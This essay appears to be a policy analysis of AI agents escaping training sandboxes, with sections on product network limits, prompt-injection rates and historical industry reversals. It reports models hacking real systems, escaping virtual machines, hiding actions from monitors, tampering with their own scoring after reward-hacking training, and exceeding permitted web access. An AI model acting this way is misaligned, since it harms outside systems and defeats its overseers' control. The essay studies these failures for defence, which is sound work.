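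OpenAI tested the isolation by red-teaming it, giving teams of its strongest hacking models the code and settings of isolated copies of its systems and instructing them to break out. Diario TI reports that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, probably much less than eleven days of stopped training. The agents escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between machines that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They also found a serious flaw in Brotli, a data-compression library that Google developed and many web servers use. The library's maintainers released corrected versions on 21 October, so the exercise also benefited other Brotli users.

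OpenAI said flaws in its remaining connected services gave the agents "limited forms of internet access". In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, it also said the agents found no route they could "easily exploit" while hiding from the monitors. Both statements can be true if the routes out were hard to use or easy to detect. But the second is then reassuring only if the monitors work and someone acts on their alerts.

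Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI-safety research organisation, said on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One of them, they said, would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

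### Other developers, and events since October

Engadget reports that Google has had incidents of its own, but Google doesn't appear to have announced a comparable cut, and neither do Meta, xAI or the large Chinese developers. People outside these companies can't tell whether a given company disconnected quietly, changed nothing, or never trained its models on the live web. Anthropic, for instance, didn't use the live web when it taught Claude to use a computer in 2024.

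If one of the silent companies is still training on the live web, and its agents improve noticeably faster than OpenAI's over the next year, OpenAI would come under pressure to reconnect. So far it has not done so. It reaffirmed its policy on 18 November, when it described cutting the entire cluster of computers off from the internet and setting its strongest models to attack the barrier continuously. It also said that its new requirements were slowing releases. Anthropic does not appear to have restored live access either. But the restrictions are only a few months old, and no developer that adopted them has yet seen a connected rival pull ahead.

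### Engineering failure or a deeper problem

Everyone agrees that the models got out partly because people made mistakes. They disagree about whether those mistakes are the whole explanation, and the answer determines what should happen before anyone reconnects models to the internet.

The argument that the incidents were engineering failures is strongest for Anthropic's four hacking cases. One partner had built all four exercises, the same type of mistake left each of them online, and Claude had been given a false description of its environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* says this false information was accidental. Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misaligned models. Such exercises ask a model to attack whatever it can find, so a model that does so is following its instructions. Axios'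 *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) observed that both companies' models seemed to stay on their assigned tasks and weren't pursuing goals of their own. On this view, the remedy is to seal the sandbox properly, write clear instructions and watch the logs, none of which requires progress on alignment.

In July, Anthropic concluded that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, because Claude repeatedly said so in its written reasoning. It changed its mind in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and editing the evidence the model could see. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same tool results one at a time, without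 the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic called the model's behaviour biased reasoning, meaning that it interpreted the evidence in whatever way let the task continue, and named recklessness as a second fault.

The most encouraging part of the July account was that the research model stopped on its own. But in most of Anthropic's reruns of that case, the model kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

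Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents and tested newer models in them. In the recreated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Newer training seems to have helped, but 30% is still a lot. The models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do on the real internet.

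Anthropic found no single cause for this behaviour, but one experiment suggests a contributing one. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked simulated outside companies and tampered with its own scoring. Before that training, the same model behaved much better. A model rewarded often enough for getting results by any means may learn to treat barriers as something to get around. Anthropic set out to make this model misbehave, so the experiment demonstrates a mechanism but doesn't prove that it caused the summer's attacks.

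The strongest evidence against the purely operational view comes from two sets of cases in which isolation from the internet had not failed. The UK institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5, and in the October cases Claude generally had permission to use the web but exceeded its limits. OpenAI's July attack also doesn't fit the explanation of one confused model following instructions, since hundreds of agents took part in it together. Anthropic found no coordination, concealment or goals beyond the assigned task in its own four cases, so the two companies may have been dealing with somewhat different faults.

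Configuration errors probably explain how most of the models reached the internet, and training probably explains much of what they did there. Anthropic holds a similar view. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four hacking cases, but it also wants Claude to behave well when isolation fails. Both explanations support disconnecting the models, but they differ on when to reconnect them. If the problem was engineering, a company could reconnect its models as soon as it had tested its barriers and fixed its shutdown mechanism. If the models themselves are part of the problem, the company has reason to keep them isolated until their behaviour improves. Nobody has a test that reliably predicts behaviour on the live web, and Anthropic's own checks before release gave it no warning about Mythos 5.

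### Why the cut was possible in training, and why products are different

In the game between Ash and Birch, two developers that have both connected can stay stuck even after they learn that incidents are worse than they thought. OpenAI and Anthropic still cut live internet access, at least in their own laboratories. Several things made this easier for them than it is for Ash and Birch.

Very few people had to agree to the cuts. OpenAI owns or controls its training systems, writes the training tasks and employs the researchers whose work slowed down. Thousands of firms have built tools for its products, but no outside business depended on its models reaching live websites during training. Anthropic needed outside testers to cooperate with its August rules, and it could ask them to because it decides who gets to test its unreleased models.

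The shock also reached both companies at about the same time. Anthropic might not have searched its records in July if OpenAI had kept quiet, since none of Anthropic's victims had complained. Each company then had to notify victims and answer to a government. Developers can normally ignore harm to outsiders when deciding whether to connect their systems, but now that harm had consequences for the developers themselves. Both companies acted without waiting for an industry-wide agreement, though both have said they would welcome coordination, and employees of several AI companies had signed a letter asking for it in July.

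The developers could also use saved web pages instead. These can be stale or incomplete, but that matters much less in training than it does for customers. A model can learn to compare sources or fill in a form using last month's pages, and the developer knows that the answer to a task hasn't changed overnight. Missing pages are still a problem, but the developer can leave out tasks that need them, which it can't do with customers' questions.

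Finally, the cuts slowed research and delayed releases, but users lost nothing they could see. A subscriber asking ChatGPT for the next day's train times in October would have noticed no difference.

The example is much weaker evidence about products, which don't meet these conditions. Nadia can't find out from a stored copy of the web whether the restaurant has a table on Sunday. Withdrawing live access from customers would also affect everyone who has built on it, and a rival could advertise that it still offers live access.

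The companies also argue that products are safer, and this argument deserves some weight. Anthropic tested the safeguards on its released models against the records of its three main incidents. The safeguards that block hacking in Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three, and those that block dangerous actions in its programming agent would have stopped two. A customer who asks for a dinner booking also isn't telling the model to break into anything. But the October cases began with ordinary tasks such as looking up records, and they caused little harm partly because the tasks were small. The companies making this assessment also earn money from connected products.

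The companies' treatment of their own staff's agents is a better guide to how they treat a connection they value. OpenAI says it learned from the Hugging Face attack not to rely on sandboxes alone, and it now monitors every internal use of models with tools. It accepted the burden of monitoring those models rather than take them offline and lose the benefit of having them connected.

OpenAI relies on isolation most heavily during research, then more on alignment and surrounding system controls as it gives a model wider access. A model that has only browsed saved pages will now first use a live website when an employee or a customer sends it there. Testing offline protects outsiders from an unfinished model, but it also gives the developer fewer chances to see how the model behaves on sites it can actually affect. Anthropic raised this problem in July, before its wider restriction, when it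 called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of testing with internet access against the risks.

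## What can replace an open connection in products

Once a customer sends a model to a live website, the barriers around the training environment no longer protect anyone, so any limits have to be part of the product. Developers already sell products with several settings between no connection and an open one.

Suppose Nadia's dishwasher stops draining and she asks an agent to get it repaired this week. With an open connection, the agent makes 14 tool calls. In ten of them, it only reads information: two pages about the error code, a search for local repair firms, the websites of three firms, each firm's free appointments, and Nadia's calendar. The other four change something. The agent submits a booking form, pays a €40 deposit, adds the visit to her calendar and asks the caretaker by email to let the engineer in. At ten seconds a call, the job takes under two and a half minutes.

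The table gives rough estimates for the same job under each setting, assuming that Nadia spends a minute making the request and checking the result, 15 seconds on each approval, two minutes per firm if she has to look up appointments herself, and nine minutes if she has to do the booking, payment, calendar entry and email.

| Setting | Agent's tool calls | Approvals | Nadia's time |
|---|---|---|---|
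| Open connection | 14 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Stored web | 6 | 0 | 16 minutes |
| Live reading, no actions | 10 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Allowlist that includes a booking platform | 9 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Approval before every call | 14 | 14 | 4½ minutes |
| Approval before the four changes | 14 | 4 | 2 minutes |
| Separate accounts with few rights | 14 | 0 | 1 minute, after 20 minutes of setup |

### A stored web

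With only saved pages, the agent can explain the error code and name three firms, but it can't check who is free on Thursday, and one of the firms may have closed since the pages were saved. The developer pays to collect and refresh the pages, and Nadia loses a quarter of an hour.

Programmers give up less, because software manuals change slowly. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, searches an OpenAI-maintained index of web pages unless the user asks for live results or gives Codex full access to the computer, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The index reduces the agent's exposure to hostile live pages, but OpenAI still tells users to distrust the results.

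ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode goes furthest in this direction. OpenAI launched it in February 2026 for a small group of high-risk users and has since opened it to eligible personal accounts. Besides limiting browsing and agents, it removes file downloads, shopping agents and most images in replies, according to OpenAI. Images matter because fetching one from the web is also an outgoing request, as The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* points out. Connected apps remain a weak point, because in workspaces run by an employer Lockdown Mode doesn't switch off every app, and an administrator has to decide which are safe. The setting also doesn't affect Codex's network access, so a journalist who turns it on in ChatGPT could still run that coding agent fully connected.

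### Reading without acting

An agent that can read live pages but can't submit anything could find Nadia a free slot on Thursday at eight and give her the link. She would fill in the form herself. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar limit for programmers using the cloud version of Codex, which runs on OpenAI's computers. They can restrict the agent to the types of web request meant for fetching information.

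Read-only access prevents a wrong booking but does little against theft, because an agent that can see Nadia's calendar can still leak its contents through the web addresses it opens. It also doesn't prevent every change, since some websites cancel a booking or confirm a subscription when anyone opens a link.

### Allowlists

An allowlist lets an agent complete the whole task if the sites it needs are on the list. With the dishwasher's manufacturer, a booking platform, her email and her calendar approved, Nadia's agent finishes in nine calls. However, it won't find the nearby repairer who takes bookings on his own website, so he loses the job to a firm on the platform.

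Lists work better for programming, where agents return to the same few dozen sites for software packages. Codex's cloud version offers an empty list, a preset of 71 common domains, or the whole internet. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, offers similar choices, according to Kiro's *Internet Access*. GitHub (2025) gave its Copilot agent a recommended list that users can extend, refuse or switch off. When the firewall blocks a request, the agent leaves a warning in its proposed code change.

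Many of Codex's 71 permitted domains let anybody open an account and upload files, so a hijacked agent could still send a company's code to an attacker's page on one of these sites. Willison warned of this in June 2025, although he thought OpenAI's overall approach was sensible. The security company PromptArmor reports that researchers have demonstrated such thefts through the preset list and that the methods still work. GitLab, which runs a platform for software projects, adds that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains access to whatever that service can reach.

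Lists can also fail silently. GitLab's agent runs in a sandbox that enforces its list, but if the sandbox can't start, the task runs anyway without limits, leaving a warning in the log. GitLab has since added a setting that makes such tasks fail instead, but an administrator has to turn it on.

### Approval before each action

Asking Nadia for approval first keeps every capability. Most of the delay comes from waiting for her. If she goes into an hour-long meeting just before a prompt appears, a job of a few minutes takes an hour. The protection depends on her reading the prompts.

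Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Those figures don't prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but the decline within a session is hard to explain except by fatigue.

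People also find ways to avoid approval prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits nearly anything. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, users there had to approve almost every command or give it full access.

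When Claude Code asked users to approve a whole plan, they rejected it 39% of the time. Plans are easier to judge than single commands and come up less often. So Nadia would probably do better with one question ("Thursday at eight, €40 deposit, and shall I email the caretaker?") than with four.

Both companies have started to replace the person with a second model that reviews the agent's actions. In the Anthropic study, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). Humans caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the total to 943. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 720 went beyond its sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer route for four of the seven, which left three questions for a human.

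Automated review uses extra computing, which Anthropic no longer charges its subscribers for, and it makes mistakes. An earlier version of Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic conceded that the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers tricked OpenAI's reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) also observes that a harmful plan can consist of harmless-looking steps. A person or model that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan.

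### Separate accounts with few rights

Instead of watching the agent, Nadia could give it less to misuse: its own email address, a calendar that shows only when she is busy, and a prepaid card with €60 on it. She wouldn't need to approve anything, and a hijacked agent could lose her €60 and reveal when she is out, which is much better than losing her whole inbox. This takes time to set up and is somewhat awkward, because the repair firm's replies go to an address she doesn't normally read, and a warranty claim may require her own login.

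Companies do the same with credentials, the digital keys that let software into an account. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares the options. An ordinary key is simplest, but the agent may leak it. A key that expires within minutes is safer, but many services don't support the system that issues it. Cloudflare, which sells such tools, favours a go-between that adds the key to each request once the request has left the sandbox, so the agent never holds the key. Claude Code's web version uses a go-between to access code repositories, according to InfoQ (2025), and Codex's cloud version deletes secret keys before the agent starts. A go-between prevents the agent from stealing the key but not from misusing it, so the key still needs narrow rights.

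### How often prompt injection succeeds

Attacks now succeed much less often, at least in the developers' own tests. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that planted instructions had succeeded against its browser agent in 23.6% of attempts without safeguards and 11.2% with them. In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic had commissioned, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against current coding agents connected to a browser. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models using the automated check. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Codex's automatic review on and 19.03% with full access.

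The comparison between companies calls for caution because Anthropic paid for it, it left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Zero successes in 720 attempts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the attempts were ten repeats each of 72 scenarios, and repeats of the same scenario aren't independent. If 4% of all attack scenarios worked, a sample of 72 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. Attackers can also choose how many agents to target. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and the attack works on one in a thousand, it produces a hundred victims.

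These rates are low enough to make connected agents tolerable for ordinary errands, but too high to justify removing the other limits, particularly for people an attacker would target individually.

### What developers have done with defaults

Codex launched on 16 May 2025 as a cloud service. It could download what a project needed during setup, but OpenAI disabled internet access before the model started work. On 3 June, OpenAI let users turn on access during tasks, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025). Later that month the switch disappeared for some customers, who complained in *Codex missing internet access controls*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One called it a "killer feature" and the only reason to choose Codex over its rivals. A few complaints are weak evidence, but they suggest that users will accept having internet access off by default more readily than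 losing the option to turn it on.

The main coding agents now start with these limits:

| Agent | Internet access unless someone changes it |
|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | None for commands; searches use stored pages |
| Codex in the cloud | Open during setup, off while the agent works |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package sites and others on Anthropic's list |
| Claude Code on the user's computer | No network sandbox; for most subscribers, an automated check on riskier actions |
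| GitHub Copilot's coding agent (July 2025) | GitHub's recommended list |
| GitLab's agent | A fixed baseline plus approved sites |

Default limits on network access have mostly stayed in place. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, from November 2026, describes commands as still running offline by default. This blocks direct uploads but also stops the agent from downloading software it legitimately needs. An agent could still plant malicious code in a package on the user's computer, and the user's editor might later run that code outside the sandbox. The one clear loosening came in January 2026, when OpenAI turned on web search by default for Codex on users' computers, though the results come from stored pages.

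Human approval requirements have loosened much more. In March 2026 Claude Code still asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August, new sessions on most subscriptions used the automated check instead, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. OpenAI leaves its automated review off unless the user chooses it, but in August it removed the Codex setting that asked before every command not known to be safe, according to Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026). These changes nominally give users less control, but judging by the tester study, they probably block more dangerous actions than the prompts did.

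Browser agents can't start offline because their job is to browse the web, so developers instead limit their account access and actions. For example, when OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025, users could run its agent logged out of their accounts, and on some sensitive sites, such as bank websites, the agent paused unless the user was watching.

### Which settings could become the default

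For coding agents, a restricted network is already close to an industry default. Codex has kept its commands offline by default for 18 months while competing with Claude Code, which has no network limit on a user's own computer unless the user adds one. Codex's survival doesn't prove that users like the limit, since they can lift it and OpenAI hasn't published how many do. The rules OpenAI sets for its own staff are better evidence. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that staff can't override rules requiring Codex to stay in its sandbox, search only stored pages, and get approval before contacting an unfamiliar site. OpenAI is racing to automate its own research, and it evidently thought its programmers could work under these rules.

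Developers could tighten this further with few drawbacks. Claude Code could turn on its network sandbox by default, although the sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use, because an agent that can't reach anything dangerous needs to ask for permission less often. Fewer prompts also make users more likely to keep the sandbox on.

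Chatbots need a different mixture, because using only stored pages would raise Nadia's effort from one minute to sixteen. A chatbot could instead search stored pages first and open live ones only when the answer depends on today's information. It could also keep live browsing apart from private data. The part of the system that visits repair firms' websites needs only "Thursday or Friday morning", not the rest of her calendar. Most users wouldn't notice this separation, so it could become standard without driving them away, but the developer would have to rebuild the product around it.

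For agents that spend money or send messages, the most promising default is that the user approves the whole plan once, an automated check runs on each step, and spending is capped. Read-only access would prevent agents from doing these tasks, and people stop reading approval prompts that appear before every step. Separate accounts for agents would protect users best, but they will spread slowly until banks, email providers and shops offer them, which no AI developer can arrange alone.

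Most of these settings protect the customer better than they protect everyone else. Nadia has a reason to check a payment from her own card, but little reason to check whether her agent is flooding a repair firm's booking page with requests or bypassing its login. Network limits and automated checks can protect the firm too, if the developer writes the firm's interests into the rules.

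## When other industries have reversed an established practice

Tighter defaults would limit AI agents one product at a time. Other fields have sometimes gone further and given up, or sharply restricted, something that most of their members did. Biologists did this in about three years, chemical makers took decades, and Google promised to do the same with advertising cookies but didn't. The five cases in this section were hand-picked, so they can suggest what makes a reversal work but can't prove it.

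### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that such genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that researchers use constantly and that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

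By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Worried colleagues went to the US National Academy of Sciences, which turned to Paul Berg. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and joining animal-virus DNA to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". Cohen and Boyer, who were among those with the most to gain from carrying on, also signed and so volunteered to stop. Many scientists protested, but everyone complied.

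The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, and most of them agreed that the work should resume behind barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. The lowest level included lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory, and the highest included air locks and a shower on the way out. The statement also recommended using bacteria too frail to live outside a laboratory. Some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, stayed off limits.

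The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. For one grade of weakened bacteria, the guidelines allowed an expected survival rate outside the laboratory of about one in 100 million. Congress considered laws but passed none. Legislation was mostly unnecessary because the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money. Experience then showed that the dangers were small, and the NIH began loosening the rules at the end of 1978.

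This was the easiest of the five reversals. The technique was barely two years old and had no customers, and researchers lost little more than time by stopping.

### CFCs, 1974 to 2010

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but meanwhile lobbied for delay.

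The move away from CFCs began with a customer, the household-goods company Johnson Wax, which announced in 1975 that it would drop them from its spray cans. Other brands followed, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978. European producers kept selling CFCs for these uses, and Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. DuPont also stopped funding research on substitutes, because no customer would pay more for them while CFCs were still on sale.

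British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The next year, while scientists were still arguing about its cause, DuPont supported international limits on CFCs. The company always said it had followed the science, and its own scientists had concluded that growing production would thin the ozone layer. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also had a commercial motive. CFCs were no longer very profitable, while the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. But DuPont could sell the substitutes only if governments made everybody switch.

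Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production and use by 1998. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, though the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer* noted that the company gave no date. Later meetings brought the deadline for rich countries forward to the end of 1995 and gave developing countries until 2010.

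The treaty also pressed countries to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting to them in 1993. It also raised the possibility of banning goods that contained CFCs or were made with them. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) treats South Korea as perhaps the most important case. Korea could probably have made all the CFCs it needed, but in 1989 it exported $13.5 billion of electronics, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets. The threat persuaded Korea to join in 1992. A year later, the members dropped the part of the threat that covered goods merely made with CFCs. They could not have enforced it, because CFCs used to clean circuit boards leave no detectable trace in the finished boards.

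India and China also wanted money. Rich countries set up a fund with $160 million for its first three years, plus $80 million for those two countries. Membership then rose quickly, because each new member shrank the market left to outsiders. In Arthur's account of lock-in, each adopter of a technology makes it more attractive to the next, whereas here each country that joined gave the others more reason to abandon one.

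By 2018 the treaty had ended 99% of world production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from the US atmospheric agency NOAA, explains how scientists detected production that violated the treaty. Measurements from two networks with 13 remote sites showed that by 2013 one gas, CFC-11, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Emissions had risen from about 56,000 tonnes a year to about 70,000, and roughly half of the rise came from eastern Asia. Scientists announced the problem in 2018, after the producers had hidden their output for about five years, and in 2019 emissions fell to 52,000 tonnes.

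### Open mail relays, mid-1990s to 2002

An open relay is a mail server that passes on email from anyone to anyone. Older mail software often worked this way by default, which was handy for travelling employees. In the mid-1990s spammers began using other people's relays to hide where their messages came from.

Volunteers and system administrators responded with education and blocklists, which are public lists of addresses that have sent or passed on spam. Other mail servers refused mail from listed addresses, so a company that left its relay open could find its own email blocked. By 2002 there were also good substitutes for open relays, such as requiring a password or letting staff send mail through a web page. Krueger (2002), in *The Spam Battle 2002*, judged that these alternatives, together with the risk of abuse, had made open relays unacceptable.

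Hoffman (2002), in *Allowing Relaying in SMTP*, measured the decline by trying to send a test message through 500 randomly chosen servers:

| Date | Share that relayed the message |
|---|---|
| January 1998 | 51.8% |
| July 1998 | 36.4% |
| July 1999 | 17.6% |
| January 2001 | 6.4% |
| August 2002 | Under 1% (2 servers) |

Hoffman drew the servers from the addresses on an email trade group's mailing lists, so they were probably better run than most. Still, the share that were open relays fell from half to almost none in under five years, though no law required it. When American and other agencies wrote to over 1,000 relay operators in 2003, a lawyer for the US Federal Trade Commission said, "It's not illegal to run an open relay," according to a news report quoted in *News Article* (Shafranovich, 2003), a post to a spam-research mailing list.

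Spam kept growing anyway. Hoffman's conclusion that its volume had nothing to do with the number of relays goes too far, because a spammer needs only a few. A post on the same mailing list, *Are open relays on the decline?* (2003), reported that one blocklist still held about 200,000 of them. Spammers had also moved on to badly configured web proxies, insecure contact forms on websites, and new servers in countries that had just come online. Krueger mentions an American politician's campaign that sent its advertisements through a Korean primary school. The reversal worked, but it didn't stop the spam that had prompted it.

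### Adobe Flash, 2010 to 2020

Flash was an Adobe browser add-on that played video, games and animation, and nearly every desktop computer had it. Apple never allowed it on the iPhone, so websites needed another way to show this content to iPhone users. In April 2010 Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, publicly attacked Flash's security, reliability and battery use, as MIT Technology Review's *Steve Jobs Unleashes Harsh Criticism of Flash* (2010) reported. Apple stopped installing Flash on new Macs the same year, according to *Adobe Announces Flash Distribution and Updates to End* from WebKit, the project behind Apple's browser.

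The damage Flash did was easy to see. A security firm found that eight of the ten weaknesses criminals' ready-made hacking kits exploited most in 2015 were in Flash (ITPro, *Adobe will finally retire Flash in 2020*). Browser makers restricted it in steps. In 2016 Google's Chrome began blocking Flash content that users couldn't see, such as visitor-counting code. This hidden content reportedly made up 90% of all Flash on the web (Tom's Hardware's *Google Chrome To 'De-Emphasize' Flash Starting Next Month* describes the plan). After that, users had to click to run the rest.

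In July 2017 Adobe set December 2020 as the end date for Flash. Adobe's reason, given in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* (2017), was that open web standards could now do most of what Flash did, and it named Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as collaborators. Flash use was already falling quickly. The share of Chrome's daily desktop users who visited a page with Flash fell from over 80% in 2014 to 17% in 2017, according to *So long, and thanks for all the Flash* (Laforge, 2017), and to 8% in 2018, according to Wccftech's *End of Flash Is Close*. The end date mostly completed a decline caused by Apple's refusal to support Flash and by new browser defaults.

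On 12 January 2021 Adobe blocked Flash content from running in its player, including on computers whose owners had never uninstalled it. But Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL* lists a partner that sells continued support to businesses and a separate distributor for mainland China.

### Third-party cookies, 1997 to now

A third-party cookie is a small file that a company stores in someone's browser while they visit a different company's website. It lets advertisers recognise the same person across many sites. A 1997 internet standard required browsers to refuse such cookies by default. Netscape and Microsoft, which made the main browsers, ignored it.

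Mozilla's Firefox began blocking known tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Apple's Safari blocked all third-party cookies in March 2020. In January 2020 Google promised to remove third-party cookies within two years from Chrome, which has about two-thirds of the world's browsing. It postponed the removal in 2021, in 2022 and again in April 2024, after a trial that switched the cookies off for 1% of users. In July 2024 it abandoned the removal and proposed asking users to choose whether to allow the cookies. It dropped that plan in April 2025, and later that year it retired most of the advertising tools it had built as replacements.

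Google earns most of its money from advertising, and so do the publishers that carry its ads. In Google's 2019 experiment, turning off third-party cookies cut advertising revenue at 500 large publishers by 52% on average. Rival advertising firms complained that Google would still have its own data from search and YouTube. Britain's competition regulator took the complaint seriously, and in 2022 Google formally committed not to remove the cookies until the regulator was satisfied. Publishers stood to lose a lot of money and could complain to a regulator, while most of the people being tracked didn't know it, and few could have pointed to a specific time when a cookie harmed them.

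### What separates the four successes from the failure

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Open relays | Flash | Cookies in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to agree | Researchers worldwide, most with one funder | Fewer than six big producers, then nearly every government | Thousands of server operators, separately | Adobe and a few browser makers | Google, with a regulator watching |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria, safer laboratories | Dearer chemicals, and some cheaper processes | Passwords, webmail | Open web standards | Google's tools, which rivals distrusted |
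| Visibility of harm | None yet | Ozone hole from 1985 | Spam every day | Hacked computers | Low |
| Who paid | Researchers, in time | Users, a little each | Operators, a little each | Sites that had to rebuild | Publishers and advertisers, heavily |
| How others checked | NIH review | Trade reports, air samples | Anyone could send a test message | Browsers refused to run it | Anyone could inspect the browser |
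| First warning to reversal | About 3 years | 13 years to a treaty, 21 to the end of production in rich countries | 5 to 7 years | About 10 years | None after 29 years |

The number of actors mattered less than one might expect. Thousands of relay operators who had never met closed their servers. Google controlled Chrome's cookies but dropped its plan to remove them, even though the removal would have been easy to check.

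In this small sample, the best predictor of whether a practice is reversed is who would lose money from the change. Google helped end Flash but failed to end third-party cookies, though it had much the same power over Chrome in both cases. The obvious difference is that Google didn't depend on Flash for revenue. DuPont agreed to give up CFCs when the substitute looked more profitable.

In the four successful reversals, someone could also penalize those who kept the old practice. The NIH could cut off grants, treaty members could refuse trade, mail servers could reject messages, and browsers could stop running the content. Publishers who kept using cookies in Chrome faced no such penalty.

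Substitutes didn't always exist before an industry reversed a practice. In 1987, American companies insisted that they had no affordable replacement for CFCs. Texas Instruments then redesigned its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. Industries probably overestimate the cost of giving up a practice, partly because they have had no reason to look for alternatives.

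### Training and testing

On these conditions, live internet access during AI training looks much more like recombinant DNA than like cookies. Few developers had to agree, saved pages could replace live ones, and withdrawing access mostly caused delay. Objections to training on the live web date from WebGPT in 2021, about five years before the withdrawals of 2026. Harm had already occurred by the time of the withdrawals, whereas Berg's group acted before anybody had been hurt.

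The comparison is weaker on when to relax the rules. Biologists loosened theirs because years of work with much the same weakened bacteria had gone well. AI developers replace their models every few months, and good behaviour by one model doesn't show much about how a stronger successor will behave. Nobody can estimate a model's chance of misbehaving on the live web with anything like the confidence behind "one in 100 million". Proposals to base AI rules on a model's abilities follow the Asilomar principle, but they lack a comparable measurement of risk.

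The biologists also had a common funder. Developers of advanced AI raise money from private investors who want faster progress, and no single funder could make all of them comply by threatening to withdraw its money.

The weakest part of a reversal would be checking that developers comply. CFC-11 producers needed buildings and raw materials, and they leaked gases that scientists could trace across the sea. A developer can restore internet access to a training cluster by changing network settings, perhaps in an afternoon, without releasing anything a monitoring station could detect. Website owners might notice unusual visitors, but they would struggle to distinguish a model in training from a customer's agent.

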